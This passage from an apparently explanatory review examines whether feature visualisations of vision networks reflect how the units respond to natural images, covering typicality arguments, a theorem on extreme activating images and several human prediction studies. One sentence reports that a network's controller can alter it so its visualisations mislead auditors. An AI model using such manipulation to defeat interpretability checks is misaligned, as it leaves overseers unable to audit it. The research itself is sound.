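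This is a single example, and the diffusion model may have added some of the courts because tennis photographs usually contain them. Measuring the feature on photographs of empty courts and of tennis balls elsewhere would show whether it responds to both.

Zhou and colleagues also give a more general reason to distrust the most activating image. Activation maximisation with a penalty amounts to searching for the most probable image in a distribution that favours both high activation and a low penalty. When images have many pixels, the most probable image can be very different from a typical image from that distribution.

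A simple distribution shows why. Suppose an image has d pixel values, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, where 0 is mid-grey. The density is proportional to exp(−‖x‖²/2), so the most probable image is plain grey. But ‖x‖² is the sum of d squares that average 1 each. With 10,000 pixel values it is therefore about 10,000, with a standard deviation of only 141. Nearly every image has a length ‖x‖ close to 100, while the grey image has a length of 0. Zhou and colleagues prove that

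$$P\big(\lVert x\rVert\le\tfrac12\sqrt d\big)\le e^{-9d/64}$$

Even with only 100 pixel values, the chance of drawing an image at most half as far from grey as a typical one is below one in a million.

Now add a unit that measures how much of a pattern w the image contains, a(x) = w·x, where w has length 1. The tilted distribution is

$$q_\beta(x)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,w\cdot x-\tfrac12\lVert x\rVert^2\big)\propto\exp\big(-\tfrac12\lVert x-\beta w\rVert^2\big)$$

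This is the original distribution with its centre moved from 0 to βw. For β = 4, the average activation is 4 and the most probable image is 4w, the pattern on a plain grey background. With 10,000 pixel values, a typical image with this activation contains the same amount of the pattern plus random variation of length 100, so the pattern accounts for about 0.16% of the image's squared length.

The search returns 4w even though its prior is exactly right, so a better prior would not make the result typical. Small random errors in the search would not make it typical either, since the image would still be close to 4w. Sampling from the distribution avoids the problem. These figures do not apply directly to real photographs, because their pixel values are not independent random numbers. But photographs contain a lot of varied content that the most probable image may leave out.

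### What an exaggerated image can isolate

For the unit w·x, the untypical image is more informative because it contains only the pattern that activates the unit. That pattern would be almost impossible to find in a typical image. This supports Olah and colleagues' argument that optimisation separates causes from what merely accompanies them. A feature associated with a court and a ball may be an example. If the ball causes the highest activations and courts only tend to appear with it, leaving out the court is correct.

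The argument that a unit's preferred image shows a concept works best when the unit computes a weighted sum of pixels, because adding its weight pattern w to any image raises the activation by the same amount. In a deep network, the change that raises a unit's activation most depends on the image. The preferred image can therefore show only what matters at the highest activations and miss what produces moderate ones.

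The cause of a unit's response to its preferred image may also play no part in its response to photographs. In the variant of the two-pixel example with the unit x₁ + 5x₂, the search mostly brightened the second pixel. That pixel is dark in both natural images, so it can't explain why the unit responds to (2, 0). Whether real visualisations have this problem has to be tested empirically.

### How networks process synthetic and natural images

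Geirhos and colleagues tested whether a synthetic image and photographs of the same class activate a network in the same way. If photographs of cats activate the "cat" output through units for fur and paws, a good synthetic image of a cat should activate those units too.

They used GoogLeNet and the visualisation method of Olah and colleagues, with ten randomly chosen classes and ten synthetic images per class. They compared class outputs because the correct answer is known there, which is rarely true of hidden units. For pairs of images, they calculated the rank correlation ρ between the activations in each of the network's 138 layers and sublayers. They then placed the average for synthetic images on a scale:

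$$\text{similarity}=\frac{\rho_{\text{synthetic}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}$$

The term ρ_synthetic compares synthetic images with photographs of the same class. The other two terms compare photographs with each other, one within the same class and the other across different classes. A similarity of 1 means a synthetic image of a cat resembles photographs of cats as much as they resemble one another. A similarity of 0 means it resembles them no more than a photograph of an aeroplane or a pizza does.

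The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose in the last third. Two other similarity measures gave the same result. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these visualisations do not explain how the network processes natural images.

They accept that a useful picture could differ from photographs in edges and colours, so low similarity in the earliest layers is not a serious objection. Low similarity in the middle layers is more of a problem, because Olah and colleagues had described units there as detecting textures and parts of objects.

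A reviewer asked whether the synthetic images failed only because they were unlike the training data, so Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with two other collections of photographs. One contains new photographs of the ImageNet classes, on which standard classifiers are roughly 10 to 15% less accurate, and the other contains no ImageNet classes. In all but the last few layers, photographs of the same class in both collections still resembled each other much more than synthetic images resembled ImageNet photographs. This degree of unfamiliarity therefore does not explain the result, although synthetic images may be far more unusual than either collection.

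Image layout could explain part of the difference. The largest layer has 802,816 activations, one for each channel and position, and the correlation compares them position by position. A synthetic image with cat faces scattered across it could therefore activate the right channels in the wrong places. A cat's position also varies between photographs, but photographs tend to have one main object near the centre. Averaging each channel over all positions before comparing would show how much of the difference comes from layout.

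*Feature Accentuation* applied the same test to photographs altered to strengthen a feature. Ordinary visualisations again did badly in most layers, but the paper reports that the altered photographs matched natural images better than natural images matched each other. This is probably largely because the search starts from a photograph and only has to change it slightly.

A high score would not prove that a picture is faithful, as Geirhos and colleagues point out. Suppose cows in the training photographs always stand on grass and a unit responds only to the grass. A realistic picture of a cow on grass would score well but still suggest the wrong concept. This matters most for learned priors, which are good at producing realistic pictures. Görgün and colleagues match the distributions of activations to those of real images, so a good score for their method would partly reflect what the search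 optimised.

### What the most and least activating images can establish

Geirhos and colleagues also asked how much a perfect visualisation could tell a viewer. They considered a viewer who is given the two images that activate a unit most and least, out of all possible images, along with their activations, f_max and f_min. The viewer must then predict the unit's activation f(x) on any other image x.

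Always guessing the midpoint is never wrong by more than half the range. Their theorem says that no other rule can guarantee anything better if the viewer knows only that the unit belongs to a neural network. For any rule and any unit f, there is another possible unit f′ with the same two images and activations for which the rule's prediction D satisfies

$$\max_x|f'(x)-D(x)|\ge\tfrac12(f_{\max}-f_{\min})$$

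The rule cannot even guarantee to tell whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

The proof needs only very simple functions. With two pixels between 0 and 2 and s = x₁ + x₂, consider the units

$$u=\max(0,\;2s-4),\qquad v=\min(4,\;2s)$$

Both u and v have their lowest activation, 0, at (0, 0) and their highest, 4, at (2, 2). For the natural image (2, 0), u is 0 and v is 4. A viewer who sees only the two extreme images therefore cannot tell whether the unit ignores this natural image or responds to it as strongly as possible. Each function is flat in places, so it also reaches its extremes at other images, but giving the flat parts a slight slope would make each extreme unique and barely change the result.

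Knowing more about the unit helps surprisingly little. Assuming that it is piecewise linear, like a ReLU network, and that its output never falls when a pixel brightens doesn't help the viewer, because both u and v already meet these conditions. If the function is also convex (its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points), the guaranteed error falls from half the range to a quarter, but the viewer still can't reliably tell which extreme is closer.

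Even a weighted sum can be ambiguous. The units x₁ + 3x₂ and 3x₁ + x₂ both range from 0 at (0, 0) to 8 at (2, 2), but their activations for the image (2, 0) are 2 and 6. This ambiguity depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the search instead limits the image's overall strength, its result is proportional to the weights, so the two units produce different pictures. The ambiguity also disappears with a single input, because two points determine a line.

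Limiting how steeply the activation can change also helps, but only if the limit is tight. In one dimension, the theorem still applies whenever the limit is at least twice the average slope between the two extreme images. Adversarial training tends to make networks less steep, but that alone doesn't put them below such a limit.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the misleading unit f′ need not occur in any network that people train. Geirhos and colleagues reply that their examples are simple functions that training could easily produce, but they leave open how often this happens. One version of the theorem covers trained networks, but it requires only that the unit be the best solution for some dataset. Researchers usually know that a network was trained on photographs, which may rule out many of the alternatives.

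People can also predict the responses of some units from synthetic images, although *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023) found natural examples more helpful. This is compatible with the theorem, because a viewer's guesses may happen to be right for a particular unit. Geirhos and colleagues argue that the viewer cannot know in advance whether they are.

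More pictures would reduce the ambiguity, but the theorem extends to the five or ten most activating images, since two functions can agree on all of them and differ elsewhere. It applies less clearly to images from the whole range of activation, which rule out many more functions. In the example, the activation on (2, 0) distinguishes u from v.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone who controls a network can alter it so that its visualisations mislead, and they advise outside auditors not to rely on them.

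The theory suggests that units closer to linear should be easier to interpret. The researchers tested this on 84 GoogLeNet units, starting each search from photographs that strongly activated the unit and measuring how much the gradient's direction changed. Units with less change in the first few steps tended to have higher interpretability scores in an earlier study with people (a correlation of −0.36 between change and score). A second measure, based on how far the whole search strayed from a straight line, showed no relationship with the scores, and the researchers describe the evidence as very preliminary.

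## Whether the pictures help people predict the network

A viewer may recognise everything in a picture and still be unable to predict how the unit will respond to the next photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi's 13 participants, for example, chose the reconstructions they found easier to understand, but their choices could not show whether they understood the network. A prediction test can show this by asking a person to study a unit's pictures and then pick which of two new images activates the unit more. The unit's measured activations determine the right answer, and someone who guesses is right half the time.

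The two-pixel example shows how a natural-looking picture can do worse on this test. Suppose the new images are (0, 2), with an activation of 2, and the blank image (0, 0), with an activation of 0. The viewer picks whichever is closer to the picture. After seeing the unnatural image (2, 2), the viewer correctly picks (0, 2), which is at a distance of 2, compared with 2.83 for the blank image. After seeing the natural image (2, 0), the viewer wrongly picks the blank image, which is now at a distance of 2, compared with 2.83 for (0, 2). A viewer who saw both (2, 0) and (0, 2) would pick correctly.

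People may also guess well without any pictures. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore defines the utility of an explanation as the improvement it brings:

$$U=P(\text{correct}\mid\text{with explanation})-P(\text{correct}\mid\text{no explanation})$$

### Synthetic images against real photographs

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, ran what they believe was the first prediction test on units inside a network. They tested GoogLeNet, treating each channel's average as a unit, and made synthetic images with the Fourier method from *Feature Visualization*. One side of the screen showed nine images that strongly activate the unit, and the other side showed nine that activate it least. Two ImageNet photographs, one from each end of the unit's range, appeared in the middle.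 Participants chose the one they thought would activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence and then learned the answer.

In the first experiment, ten people who knew convolutional networks judged 45 units. Synthetic images helped them answer correctly 82% of the time (± 4 points, or two standard errors), compared with close to chance with no images. With real photographs instead, the same people were right 92% of the time (± 2), more confident, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The researchers had included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised by the result.

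A second experiment, with 23 people and 80 other units, varied the number of pictures. Going from a single strongly activating image to the full set of 18 raised accuracy from 64% to 72% for synthetic images and from 73% to 91% for photographs. The extra photographs helped more, perhaps because photographs differ in more ways, which makes it easier to spot what they have in common. Experts did no better than lay participants. In the first experiment, people did not do significantly better on units chosen for their clear pictures than on random ones.

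The photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the images to be judged were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mostly want to know how a network handles natural images. That is reasonable, but a viewer can match photographs of birds on branches without knowing whether the unit responds to the birds or the branches.

Participants also rated how intuitive the synthetic images were for three units, all from a set that Olah and colleagues had selected as easy to interpret. The ratings varied widely and were neutral on average. People can evidently make good predictions from pictures they do not find especially clear.

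### Predicting the effect of hiding part of a photograph

The main argument for synthetic images is that they separate what activates a unit from what merely accompanies it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a GoogLeNet unit and made two copies, each partly covered by a plain square with sides 40% as long as the image's. In one copy the square was placed where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to say which copy activated the unit more. If the unit responds to a bird in the photograph, for example, someone who has learned this should choose the copy in which the bird is still visible.

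The test covered 18 units, with synthetic images from the same Fourier method. Each of 50 online participants per condition saw one kind of reference image:

- nine synthetic images
- nine real photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs, blurred except for the patch that activates the unit most
- no reference images

Accuracy was 67% (± 4) with synthetic images and 60% (± 3) with no reference images. The other three kinds of reference image gave 66% or 67%. Only the condition without reference images differed significantly from the rest.

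The next table compares this result with the earlier test, including an online repeat of it that Zimmermann and colleagues ran as a check.

| Test | Participants | No pictures | Synthetic images | Real photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two photographs, first experiment | 10 | near 50% | 82% | 92% |
| Two photographs, second experiment, 18 pictures | 23 | – | 72% | 91% |
| Two photographs, online repeat | 130 per condition | – | 65% | 84% |
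| One photograph with different parts hidden | 50 per condition | 60% | 67% | 66–67% |

Synthetic images had a utility, as defined above, of about 32 percentage points in the first experiment but only 7 in the occlusion test. Viewers do not need the pictures for all of those 7 points. Two rules that use no information about the unit were each right 63% of the time: choosing the copy that leaves the main object visible, and choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area.

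The low scores were not due to careless participants, since two of the researchers, who had designed the task, answered every question themselves and did only 1 to 6 points better. The questions were hard, partly because a large square often cannot cover exactly the part that matters. Accuracy tended to be higher when the two copies produced clearly different activations. Some units were easy, including one that apparently responds to yellow and black, but accuracy on most units was close to chance or just above it.

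The difficulty was the same in every condition, so it does not explain why synthetic images gave no advantage. These images may still contain causal information that photographs lack, but if so, people did not manage to use it in this test.

### Larger and newer networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* used the test with two photographs in 2023 to check whether better networks have units that are easier to understand. They might, since a larger network, for instance, has room for more units that each respond to only one kind of thing. The nine networks tested ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million, and included versions trained on 400 million images instead of about one million. At least 63 people judged units from each network, and 30 people judged each unit.

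No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which dates from 2014. With real photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network, though slightly less often for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformers. They did worse with synthetic images than with photographs for every network tested with both. Their scores with synthetic images also seemed to decline as the networks' classification accuracy rose.

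Part of that decline may come from the visualisation method. Researchers had developed the Fourier method mainly on GoogLeNet, and the study adjusted only the number of steps and the variety of the images for each network. It made no synthetic images for the vision transformers, because there was no generally accepted method and one step of the procedure by Ghiasi and colleagues seemed hard to justify. The results with photographs do not depend on the visualisation method, so they are better evidence that scale did not help.

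Synthetic images from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 led to significantly better predictions than those from an ordinary one. This is consistent with the more natural-looking inversions that Engstrom and colleagues got from adversarially trained networks. Photographs were still far more useful than synthetic images, even for the adversarially trained ResNet-50.

The scores so far come from the easiest version of the test, which pairs a photograph that activates the unit about as strongly as any in the collection with one that activates it about as weakly as any. For two of the networks, the study also used less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic images. It also dropped sharply with real reference photographs, and further still at the 95th percentile. This agrees with the theorem of Geirhos and colleagues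 about a unit's most and least activating images.

The study estimates that testing each of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would take more than 200,000 answers and cost about $25,000. Its published collection of more than 130,000 answers could help researchers build an automatic substitute. Two simple candidates, how concentrated a unit's activation is within an image and how rarely the unit activates, did not predict how well people understood the unit.

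### User studies of MACO and VITAL

Fel and colleagues gave the occlusion test to 174 people to evaluate MACO, which fixes an image's frequencies at the strengths typical of natural images. Participants saw MACO images, Fourier images or no images for class outputs of VGG16, ResNet50 and a vision transformer. Those who saw MACO images chose the right copy significantly more often than those who saw Fourier images, who did not do significantly better than those who saw no images. Making the less important areas of the MACO images transparent made no significant difference. The vision transformer was the hardest network to predict.

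This is the best evidence that a different prior can make pictures more useful, not just more attractive, but it covers only class outputs. If a MACO picture is recognisable as a shark, a participant can choose the copy in which the shark is visible, even if the picture does not show which parts of a shark raise the score. That shortcut is rarely available for a unit in a middle layer. The study also did not test real photographs, the simple baseline that had outperformed the Fourier method, so it is unknown whether MACO would beat them.

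Görgün and colleagues mainly measured clarity in their study of VITAL, which matches the activations of real images. Their 58 participants did three tasks:

1. They saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well a picture reflected it.
2. They saw real image crops that strongly activate an internal unit and rated how well a synthetic picture matched them.
3. They described a picture of a class in their own words, without knowing the class.

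VITAL did best on all three. In the first two, it received roughly ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) as the other methods. For the third, a text encoder measured how close each description was to the class name, and VITAL's median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than any other method's.

None of these tasks required participants to predict an activation. The second task also favours VITAL, because its search tries to reproduce how the network responds to crops of the same kind. The third is more demanding, since participants had no hint of the answer. But a correct description shows only what the picture depicts, and VITAL's class pictures can include things that the class output ignores. Görgün and colleagues also ran a second study, following the protocol of Fel and colleagues, in which participants chose between options, and they report that VITAL did best there too. They describe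 this study as similar to the matching task, so it may be closer to a prediction test than the ratings are.

### Stronger priors and the missing test

The published accuracy figures are therefore for pictures made with fairly weak priors, mostly by the Fourier method. None of these studies tested a deep image prior, an inverse network or a trained generator. No prediction test of these three methods is known, though one may exist. Ponce and colleagues came closest by comparing evolved images with new photographs, but they used a network to measure the similarity and did not ask people to predict anything.

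Recent work with diffusion models has relied on other evidence. Raters judged how clear the shared concept was in EnergyDPS's pictures, but did not predict how a unit would respond to a new image. Szokalski and Modrzejewski compared their pictures with dataset examples by eye, arguing that there is still no accepted measure of human interpretability. *Structured Visual Landscape* (2026) edits images with a diffusion model and reports how strongly the edited images activate a unit and how realistic they look. Its images raised the activation of one unit in a vision transformer more than an earlier method's images did, but the concept they showed seemed more ambiguous.

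It is hard to say how much images made with a strong prior would help people, but the results with photographs give a rough idea, because a perfect generator that drew natural images with high activations would produce something like dataset examples. Its images might help people much more than the Fourier method's do in predicting responses to whole photographs, but no more in predicting the effect of hiding a part. A real generator's images could help less than photographs if the generator added details that the unit ignores. They could help more if researchers used the generator to vary one detail at a time, which a fixed collection of photographs rarely allows.

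### Pictures as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of synthetic images can reply that nobody should use them alone. Olah and colleagues recommended viewing them beside dataset examples, as they did with the fur-texture unit. Fel and colleagues present feature visualisation as a supporting tool to use with methods that extract concepts from real images.

In the occlusion test, participants did no better with five photographs and four synthetic images than with nine photographs. This counts against the idea that the two kinds of image generally complement each other, but it is not decisive. Each synthetic image replaced a photograph instead of adding to the set, and participants typically spent only a few seconds on each question. A researcher who studies one unit for an afternoon can compare the two kinds of image more carefully.

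A stronger defence is that the pictures only have to suggest hypotheses for researchers to check. A method can be useful for this even if it helps with few units, as the dumbbells with arms attached show. Average accuracy over random units does not measure this usefulness. But photographs suggest hypotheses too, and checking a wrong one takes time, so synthetic images have to lead to discoveries that researchers would not have made from photographs alone.

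*Understanding AI from the Inside* proposes a measure better suited to this use, debugging utility, which is how much an explanation increases the probability that people find and repair an error. None of the user studies described here measured it. To do so, one could train classifiers with a known bias, as Carnemolla and colleagues did with faces, then give one group of researchers only photographs and another group both photographs and synthetic images. If the second group found and fixed the bias more often in the same amount of time, that would directly support the defence.
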